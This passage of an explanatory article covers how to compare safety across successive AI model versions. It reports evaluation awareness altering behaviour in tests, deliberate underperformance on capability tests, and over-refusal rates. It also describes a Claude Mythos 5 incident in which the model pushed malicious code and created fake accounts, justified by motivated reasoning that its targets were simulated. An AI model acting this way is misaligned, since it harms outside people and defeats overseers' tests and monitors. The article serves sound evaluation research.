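| | Confidence | Accuracy | (a − c)² | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
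|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| New version | 95% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.1825 |

The Brier score improves even though the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 15. A developer who reported only the Brier score could claim that calibration had improved when it had worsened. The score is still suitable for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy doesn't change.

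MASK uses a similar idea, comparing a model's statements with the model's beliefs instead of with the truth. Ren and colleagues prefer such measures to adjustments, because researchers easily drop an adjustment once a test becomes popular. They say this happened in research on robustness to corrupted inputs, where later measures stopped controlling for capability.

A low calibration error isn't enough to make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

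### Capability or release date?

Adjusting for capability assumes that capability drives the safety score, but newer models usually have both more capability and more recent safety training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. This makes it hard to tell whether differences in safety scores come from capability or from more recent safety training.

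Parikh tried to separate the effect of capability from that of release date. Giving in to pressure correlated at −0.64 with capability and −0.67 with release date. The correlation with capability fell to −0.23 when he held the date fixed, and the correlation with the date fell to −0.10 when he held capability fixed. Neither remaining correlation is clearly different from zero. Newer models may resist pressure because they are more capable or because developers have learned to train them better. If better training is the reason, a tester who adjusts for capability will subtract the benefit of that training and conclude that the developer has achieved little.

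Analyses can sometimes separate the effect of model size from that of release date, because developers keep releasing small models alongside large ones. Size therefore correlates less with release date than capability does. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how closely models agree with people about moral dilemmas, such as whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agreed more closely, and release date had no significant additional effect once the analysis included size (p = 0.76).

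A trend across many models may also fail to predict the effect of a particular update. In Parikh's second set of conversations, Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards never gave in until Claude Opus 5.5, which did so in three runs. In two of those, it took back its warnings to a user who was leaving nursing school to run an online shop. Three runs are few, and many readers would find that response kind, but the trend predicted that the model would not give in.

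Using only models from one family would make the relation more relevant to the next update, but a family rarely has enough models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores on their first seven models, but only 0.02 once they had 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Total and direct effects

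If a new version behaves better because it understands its tasks better, adjusting for capability removes that improvement from the result, although it is real and users benefit from it. Even a perfect estimate of the relation between capability and behavior would not fix this.

We can draw the ways in which an update affects behaviour as two chains of causes:

update → capability → behaviour

update → propensity → behaviour

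The total effect of the update is the whole change in behaviour, through both capability and propensity. The indirect effect is the part that goes through capability. The rest is called the direct effect because it bypasses capability, even though it goes through propensity. The distinction comes from medicine. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts how, in 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised questions such as how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks doesn't depend on changes in blood pressure.

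Suppose an agent tidies up people's computers, and we count how many important files it deletes. The old version recognises 60% of important files as important. It deletes all those it fails to recognise, and also 5% of those it recognises, because it is a little reckless. The new version recognises 90% of important files but deletes 10% of those it recognises. The table shows the share of important files deleted for each combination of capability and propensity.

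| | Old propensity (5%) | New propensity (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old capability (60%) | 43% | 46% |
| New capability (90%) | 14.5% | 19% |

The total effect is the fall from 43% to 19%, or −24 points. To find the direct effect, we hold capability at its old level and change only the propensity, which gives a rise from 43% to 46%, or +3 points. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes this as switching off the arrow from the cause to the intermediate variable, which here is capability. The change in capability accounts for the remaining −27 points.

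If we instead hold capability at its new level, the direct effect is the rise from 14.5% to 19%, or 4.5 points. As with willingness and ability, the split depends on which version is the reference, so testers should say which one they used.

Someone deciding whether to install the new version needs the total effect. The new version will delete 19 important files in every 100 instead of 43, and the reason doesn't matter to them. The developer also needs the direct effect, because it shows that training has made the model more reckless, which the gain in capability currently outweighs. Once a later version recognises every important file, recklessness will cause all the remaining damage, and there will be twice as much as there would have been with the old propensity.

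A public ranking can help people choose between models without any adjustment for capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks leading models separately on text, vision and risk, with the risk score averaged over six tests. Such a ranking can't show whether a lower risk score came from a change in propensity.

### What goes wrong when we adjust

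When the aim is to find a cause's total effect, adjusting for something the cause changed is called overadjustment. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) gives an example from about 10 million births. Babies of mothers who smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die in their first month. Adjusting for birth weight lowered the figure to 2.03. But smoking impairs fetal growth, which affects both birth weight and survival, so the adjustment probably hid part of the harm.

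Overadjustment can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on women's risk of breast cancer. Education raised the risk by several routes but also lowered it by making women less likely to smoke, for an overall increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removed this protective effect from the estimate, which rose to 13 points.

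In general, adjustment shrinks the estimate if the direct and indirect effects point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, it can exaggerate the estimate or reverse it. It reverses the estimate for the file-deleting agent, where an update that cut deletions by 24 points would seem, after adjustment, to have raised them by 3. The adjusted estimate is correct as a measure of the model's propensity, but badly wrong if used to judge whether the new version is safer to use.

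Adjusting for capability is appropriate when estimating the direct effect, but a benchmark score measures the relevant capability imperfectly. Schisterman and colleagues show that adjusting for an imperfect measure removes only part of the indirect effect. In their simplest case, where all relationships are linear, the fraction that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the measure and the true capability among AI models that had the same training.

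Suppose the correlation between general benchmark scores and skill at recognising important files is 0.7. About half of the indirect effect of −27 points, or −14 points, would then remain after adjustment. Adding the direct effect of +3 gives about −11. The tester would conclude that the model had become more careful, when it had become more reckless. Measuring how well each version recognises important files would be much better.

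Adjustment can also create differences that the update didn't cause. Suppose a new training method makes models more capable. We then compare models of equal capability trained with and without it. A model that reached that level without the method must have had some other advantage, perhaps a richer developer. If richer developers also spend more on safety, the models trained without the method will look safer, even if the method doesn't change propensities. Smit and colleagues warn of this kind of bias whenever something unmeasured affects both the intermediate variable (here, capability) and the outcome (here, propensity).

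### Holding capability fixed by design

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training models that differ in only one respect. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. All the models learned from safe text, and all but one also received examples of refusals and harmful material that the researchers had rewritten to explain the dangers. The researchers introduced this extra material at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%, depending on the model.

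The models' average scores on seven capability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, but their safety differed. Before any further training, and with the usual way of generating text, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe.

The average hides a difference in knowledge. The model that received the material from the start scored 12.7% on a trivia test, while the one that began receiving it at 60% scored 5.8%. The most convincing comparison is therefore between the model that began at 60% and the one that never received the material, which scored 6.0%. These two models were within about a point of each other on every test, so their difference in safety is very unlikely to come from general capability. However, the models are tiny, and generating text a different way changed which starting time was best.

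Starting from one finished base model, which has so far learned only to predict text, and giving copies of it different further training takes fewer resources. The copies start with the same knowledge but may not have the same capability afterwards. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the Yi-1.5 base models with the chat models that their developer made from them, and the chat models were clearly better at following instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared refusals in Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's version of it, but DeepSeek's training may have changed what the model could do as well as when it refused. The tester therefore has to measure capability again after the further training, as Dong and colleagues did when they trained models to copy a steered version.

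Developers can also use checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training. If a new version ends up more capable than the old one, an earlier checkpoint probably matched the old version's capability. The developer could give that checkpoint the new version's safety training and compare it with the old version. A series of checkpoints can show when a propensity changed. If harmful compliance falls sharply during safety training while capability stays level, the safety training is the likely cause. Reblitz-Richardson's 2026 study of OLMo-3 used checkpoints in this way to find the stage that altered the model's representation of moral content.

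Matching checkpoints works best if models acquire skills in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared this order across about 100 tasks. The rank correlation was 0.70 between OLMo-2 7B and its successor OLMo-3 7B, but only 0.28 between OLMo-2 13B and Amber, a model from another developer. A checkpoint with the same overall score as the old version may therefore have a different mix of skills, especially if the training data have changed a lot.

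Outside testers have no access to checkpoints of commercial models, but they can look for released models with equal scores. Small models improve quickly, so a new small model often matches an older large one. Wang and colleagues' results include such a pair, GPT-4o from 2024 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano from 2025. They also include two successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases with similar scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

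| Model | GPQA | Harm score on *AgentHarm* | Resists hidden instructions | Judges recorded agent runs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 53% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50.3% | 58% | 94% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 22% | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 61% | 31% | 62% |

The two OpenAI models behaved similarly on the two tests in which they acted as agents. But GPT-4.1 nano was much worse at judging whether recorded runs by other agents were safe, scoring 59% where guessing would give 50%. Equal scores in science therefore don't guarantee equal skill at recognising danger. If the smaller model had also done more harm, a tester couldn't have told whether it was more willing to cause it or just less aware of the risks.

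Llama's harm score nearly tripled, while its GPQA score rose by only about three points. Greater willingness seems the most likely explanation, but *AgentHarm* gives little credit for failed attempts, and Llama 3.3 may have become much better at using tools without learning more science. A tester should therefore also compare the two versions on the harmless counterparts of the *AgentHarm* tasks.

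## Does a more capable model behave better because it recognises the test?

All the comparisons so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. A similar assumption about cars proved false in 2015, when US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. If a later Volkswagen diesel had done better in the test, it might have had a cleaner engine or just better software for recognising tests.

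Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It is partly a capability, because the model has to pick up small clues, such as a company name that sounds invented. Matching questions on difficulty doesn't control for it, because both versions may answer a question easily while only the new one recognises that nobody would ask it outside a test. Carefully matched questions may even look more artificial than ordinary ones.

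The table shows how two different updates could produce the same improvement in a test.

| | Share of tests recognised | Harm when it recognises the test | Harm when it doesn't | Harm in the test | Harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 10% | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| New version, only more aware | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| New version, better behaved | 80% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

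The first new version makes users no safer than before, unless it mistakes real work for a test. The second is safer, and although it also notices more tests, this doesn't change what it does. A developer could easily produce a version like the second, since training a model to consider whom its actions might affect could also make it examine its situation more closely.

Either explanation could therefore produce more awareness alongside less harm. Even the total effect on the test score can mislead users here, because part of it comes from the model recognising the test, which affects its behaviour only in tests.

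### Do newer models notice more tests?

By 2025, leading models could judge from a transcript whether it came from a test, and whether the test concerned skill or safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* credits this finding to Needham and colleagues and to Apollo Research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and examined the reasoning they wrote as they worked (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Statements that the results of the model's actions were fabricated appeared in fewer than 10% of runs for GPT-5.5, 24% for its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. These statements were correct, because another AI model was making up the results.

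In only 2% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Later Claude models did so much more often.

But when the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of these answers. Still, the gap suggests that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. An update can change either the model's capability to recognise a test or its propensity to mention it.

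These figures show that a tester can't assume two successive versions are equally aware of being tested. The newer models also had different training, so the figures don't prove that capability causes awareness.

### Which test does the model suspect?

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* shows that the kind of test a model suspects matters as much as whether it suspects one. The study collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to each of 55 harmful requests that often made it suspect a test. Another model then sorted the answers by what the reasoning mentioned.

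| Suspicion in the reasoning | Answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of skill | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

If an update moved a quarter of all answers from the first group to the third, and each group's refusal rate stayed the same, the overall refusal rate would rise by about 11 percentage points. Moving the same share to the second group would raise it by only 2 points. Two versions could therefore suspect tests equally often and still get very different safety scores.

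When the study compared answers to the same requests, the model still complied 32 percentage points more often if it suspected a test of skill than if it suspected a test of safety. Comparing the same requests matters because a blatantly harmful request might both look like a test and provoke a refusal, without the suspicion causing the refusal.

The study also replaced a sentence in the model's reasoning with a suspicion that it was being tested, and let the model continue from there. Compliance differed by 21.9 points depending on whether the new sentence mentioned a test of following complex instructions or a test of the ability to refuse. The paper's abstract and discussion associate suspicion of a skill test with more compliance, but its results section reports the opposite. The version in the abstract and discussion fits the rest of the data better. The evidence is still limited, because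 a sentence about the ability to refuse comes close to telling the model to refuse, and the requests were an unusual selection.

### The attack on a real developer

AISI's simulated exercises followed a real incident. In July 2026, AISI was testing models on cybersecurity exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. It had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet across 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that those 17 actions came from 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

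In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It then created fake accounts to push for approval. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Perhaps it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with different information.

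In a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from this summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked it about the attack.

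When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run, even when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

This resembles the experiments Voudouris and colleagues recommend, which vary an incentive while keeping the system fixed. Evidence that a real person would suffer did not measurably change the attack rate, but an explicit prohibition changed it substantially. The model could recognise the harm when asked, and it could stop, so its persistence looks more like a propensity than a lack of knowledge.

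There are two reasons for caution. First, a direct question draws attention to the harm, whereas in many runs the model attacked without mentioning harm. It may have failed to consider the harm, rather than considered it and carried on. Second, the evidence that the situation was real may have been too weak. Anthropic replayed a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package, and found that clearer evidence of reality changed little until it was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped.

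Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 invalid arguments in the models' answers. For example, one argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them as the attack went on. If it had simply been bad at weighing evidence, we'd expect mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models did.

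The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A model's statement that nothing is real may be an excuse, so testers can't rely on it to show what the model has recognised. Anthropic first explained its own incidents by what Claude said it believed, but later concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements.

### Did the next Claude models improve?

Mythos 5 differed greatly from its successors in the simulated exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning for the runs in which it did not.

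| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
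| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |

The three newest Claude models hardly ever attacked, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. In the replays of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that such suspicion generally led a model not to attack, so they do not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

There is some evidence of a real improvement. The main reason the newer models gave for stopping was that the attack was harmful or not allowed. Suspicion of a test that the models put into words is also unlikely to explain the whole fall in attack rate. Even if Opus 5 suspected an alignment test in 90% of its runs, and all its attacks came from the other runs, it would have attacked in only about 10% of those other runs, compared with about 60% for Mythos 5. However, the models may have had suspicions that they never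 wrote down.

Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not used. This is more informative than comparing finished models because it links the change to a particular kind of training. But the trained model may also have become better at recognising the test.

Anthropic's replication of its own incident gives a less favourable picture of the newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have refrained in a real environment, or given another justification for acting. Overall, the evidence suggests some real improvement in this kind of exercise, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is in ordinary use.

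The OpenAI models that recognised the test more often also attacked more often. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more because it concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. However, it mentioned possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, and its targets were outside the exercise whether or not they were real. The rise in attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may partly reflect greater ability, since GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles.

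Awareness can thus bias a safety score in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in use if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary. Models can also think they are in a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that put the rate of simulation awareness at 0.76% in the company's internal use of its models. They recommend counting harmful behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation.

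A test can miss a change for the worse because it leaves out the situations where the change appears, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. AISI later measured attack rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs and might otherwise have attacked more. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. That gap alone could explain why they missed the difference.

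### Making tests equally convincing

One remedy is to compare two versions only on scenarios that both rate as similarly realistic. The tester can ask each version, in a separate conversation, how likely a scenario is to be a test, and keep the scenarios that get similar ratings from both. Human ratings aren't enough, because the new version may detect clues that people miss.

The ratings depend on the models' honesty and on the wording of the question. Removing the scenarios that look most like tests may also remove the most dangerous situations, leaving scenarios too mild to reveal a difference. It is better to make the scenarios more realistic from the start. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a custom test environment for this purpose in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

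A tester can also vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. These invented harm rates show what the results might look like:

| | Obvious signs of a test | Few signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | 34% |
| New version | 5% | 25% |
| Fall after the update | 25 points | 9 points |

At least 16 points of the apparent improvement depend on the signs. Removing the remaining signs might or might not shrink the other 9 points.

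This method works only if the tester changes the clues the model uses to recognise a test. The changes can also affect more than test awareness. For example, telling a model that a person is real makes a simulation less plausible, but it also gives the model a moral reason to stop. An unusually emphatic assurance that everything is real may also look like part of a test.

### Checking against real use

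Deployment records avoid much of the problem because they show what each version did for real users. If a new version does less harm than the old one in tests but as much harm as the old one in real use, the improvement in the tests was probably superficial.

But serious harm is rare, so a comparison needs a great many records. If an update halves the rate from 10 cases per million conversations to 5, the difference across a million conversations with each version could easily be chance. Users may also give the new version harder or riskier work. A tester can correct for this by having both versions continue the same real records from the same point, as AISI did with its incident. A simulator then has to supply the results of any new actions, and the models may notice that they are simulated.

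Someone also has to find the harm in the records. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A new version whose reasoning is more convincing could therefore seem safer in the records as well as in the tests.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

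Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for a direction associated with awareness of being tested and weaken it while the model runs. If the harm rate then rises much more in the new version than in the old one, the new version's good score probably depended on recognising the test.

It is hard to weaken a model's awareness of being tested without changing anything else. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* cites work in which the directions used to do this overlapped with the model's representation of what the user intends, and other work in which unrelated directions suppressed awareness just as well. If the change also makes the model worse at understanding its user, the model may do more harm for that reason alone.

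Suppression may also leave the most important suspicions in place. When the study weakened awareness in Qwen3-32B, suspicions of a skill test fell from 28.9% to 18.7% of the remaining aware answers, while suspicions of a safety test fell only from 43.9% to 37.7%, a change that could be chance. Deleting the suspicion from the written reasoning didn't work well either, because in 66% of cases the model went on to write another of the same kind.

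To compare two versions, researchers would have to find the direction separately in each, check that suppressing it works equally well in both, and measure whether suppression damages other abilities. They would also need to apply random directions of the same strength to see how much any disturbance changes the harm rate.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test may deliberately underperform. This would distort the capability measurement that all the earlier controls rely on.

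Suppose a new version attempts 20% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, so it completes 16% of the tasks overall. The tester measures its ability on harmless twins of these tasks, where it deliberately underperforms and succeeds only 40% of the time. Dividing 16% by 40% gives a willingness of 40%, twice the true figure. If the old version's willingness was 30%, the tester would conclude that the update had made the model more willing to do harm, even though its willingness had fallen to 20%.

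One way to check whether a model is holding back is to train a copy briefly on correct answers. If the copy's score rises sharply, the model may already have had the ability, or the copy may have learned something from the training. Dong and colleagues trained models this way, and the models became much more accurate even though nothing suggested they had been holding back. Another check is to look for failures on tasks much easier than those the model completes in ordinary work, but a model that underperformed consistently could avoid this pattern.

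## What have comparisons of real successive versions shown?

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this. They asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The drop led to headlines such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

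But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered Yes would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), asked both versions the same question about 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes, and that only the default answer had changed.

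A revised version of the original study added 500 composite numbers. In the table, "prime" is the "yes" response, so a positive c means that a model leans towards "composite". The values of d′ and c come from applying the formulas to the published rates.

| Version | Primes called prime | Composites called prime | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 29.4% | 84.0% | 2.52 | −0.72 |
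| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 0.2% | 51.1% | 0.90 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 15.6% | 49.6% | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 30.2% | 76.2% | 1.64 | −0.30 |

GPT-4's criterion moved by more than 3, far more than Mistral-Small's did between the two releases. GPT-4's sensitivity also seems to have fallen, which a change of default alone would not explain.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they aren't prime. The March version handled such numbers well and identified 70% of the composites overall. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, and without those easy cases the March version showed almost no skill. The June version may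 therefore have stopped using a few shortcuts rather than lost an ability to test for primes. The June version's d′ is also very imprecise, because it answered "prime" only 13 times in 1,000.

GPT-3.5 appeared to improve greatly over the same months, but part of that gain came from reasoning before answering in June. In March it had tended to answer "No" first, and that answer counted even if the reasoning that followed reached the opposite conclusion.

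### Reasoning that GPT-4 stopped writing out

Chen and colleagues also asked how many happy numbers lie in a given range, a task where a default of Yes or No can't explain the results. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. They asked each question with and without an instruction to think step by step.

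| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. With the instruction, answers averaged 2,164 characters from the March version and 10 from the June version. The June version had evidently stopped writing out its reasoning, and it lost nearly all the benefit of the instruction.

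Chen and colleagues describe this as a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see only a change in behaviour. The June version did not write the steps, but the results don't show whether it could have. A tester could have found out by wording the instruction more forcefully, or by supplying the first step and letting the model continue.

On programming problems, a change in behaviour hid an improvement. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version solved 70% of the problems correctly, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The formatting was still a real problem for anyone whose software ran the answers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that behaviour changes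 can break a product even when the model can do everything it could before.

The study also included 100 sensitive questions that models should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had probably received a stronger safety layer and that GPT-3.5 had become less conservative. Cui and colleagues' paired rates for the same two versions of GPT-3.5 show that it had also become better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones.

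No such pair of rates is available here for GPT-4. The closest thing to a harmless set is 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, so it had clearly become more likely to decline in general. But a model may avoid giving opinions for reasons unrelated to harm, so using its refusal rate on these questions as the over-refusal rate in the formula would be wrong.

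### What developers' system cards report

Developers now publish their own comparisons in system cards, the testing reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's cards give the share of harmful requests to which a model responds harmlessly and the share of benign requests that it refuses. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) gives both rates for that model and for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

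| Model | Harmless response to harmful requests | Benign requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% | 4.89 | 0.01 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% | 5.26 | 0.61 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that Mythos Preview, the newer model, is somewhat better than Opus 4.6 at telling the two kinds of request apart and considerably more inclined to comply. But nearly all of the difference on harmful requests came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, which Anthropic had only just added. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those requests and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%.

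On the other categories, the two models handled harmful requests about equally well, and the newer one refused less than a tenth as many benign requests overall. That looks like a gain in sensitivity. On drugs, the newer model either became more willing to help or gave more usable help when it did. The overall d′ and c combine these two changes, so they may describe a shift that didn't happen in any category.

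The d′ values are also sensitive to small errors because the rates are so extreme. If the true rate of over-refusal for Mythos Preview were 0.12% instead of 0.06%, its d′ would fall by 0.2, more than half of the apparent gain. Harmless responses also include safe partial answers, not just refusals.

Other pairs allow even less. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) reports harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports 99.78%, and over-refusal of 0.23% compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests seem to have increased, as they would if the criterion had fallen. However, the 98.76% and 99.78% figures come from different cards, which may have used different requests, so a d′ calculated from them would mean little. Anthropic says the extra caution appeared mainly on prompts about chemical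 weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

Anthropic describes a similar trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, in words rather than numbers. On cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused legitimate ones more often. This again suggests a lower criterion for refusing, though sensitivity may have changed as well. In conversations, Sonnet 5 was also more likely to ask early on why the user wanted something. A grader who has to choose between "refused" and "complied" could label such a reply either way.

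Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity comes close to what Bowen and colleagues asked developers to publish. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with and without its safeguards. Without them, it was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests, and with them it performed about the same. Someone who bypassed the safeguards would therefore get more help from the newer model.

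Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its chat website rather than through training, where it is still working on the problem.

### Old refusal tests have run out of room

A model that responds harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests has almost no room to improve on that test. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 added experimental, more difficult sets of both harmful and benign requests. Harder sets make differences between versions visible again, but their scores can't be compared directly with scores from the earlier sets. The developer has to run the old version on the new set too, to tell whether a worse score reflects the model or the questions.

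In Jordan's September 2026 study, refusal rates depended heavily on the choice of prompt set. The study tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other models both judged it to be one. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

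XSTest has 250 prompts, so a single refusal is 0.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused four and GPT-5.6 Sol refused two, a difference that could easily be chance. On FalseReject, Haiku refused 45.2% and Sol 26.3%. If two versions of the same model differed this much, a developer who tested them only on XSTest would miss the change.

FalseReject's prompts are unusually likely to provoke needless refusals, so a high rate there doesn't mean that users often encounter them. The prompts are useful for showing differences between versions, but measuring the rate in ordinary use requires ordinary requests.

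The method used to count refusals can create an apparent difference between models. Searching for refusal phrases at the start of a reply gave refusal rates over all the prompts of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. The judges put the true rates at 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 declined more conversationally. An update that changed only the way a model declines could therefore appear to change its refusal rate by a large amount.

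### When a filter refuses instead of the model

A separate program, called a classifier, blocks some requests before or while the model answers. Jordan used the technical data returned with each reply to count these blocks separately from the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for 73.7% of what looked like the model's over-refusal.

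Across all 7,664 prompts, including harmful ones, Opus 5 had 794 blocks and 790 refusals by the model itself. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks.

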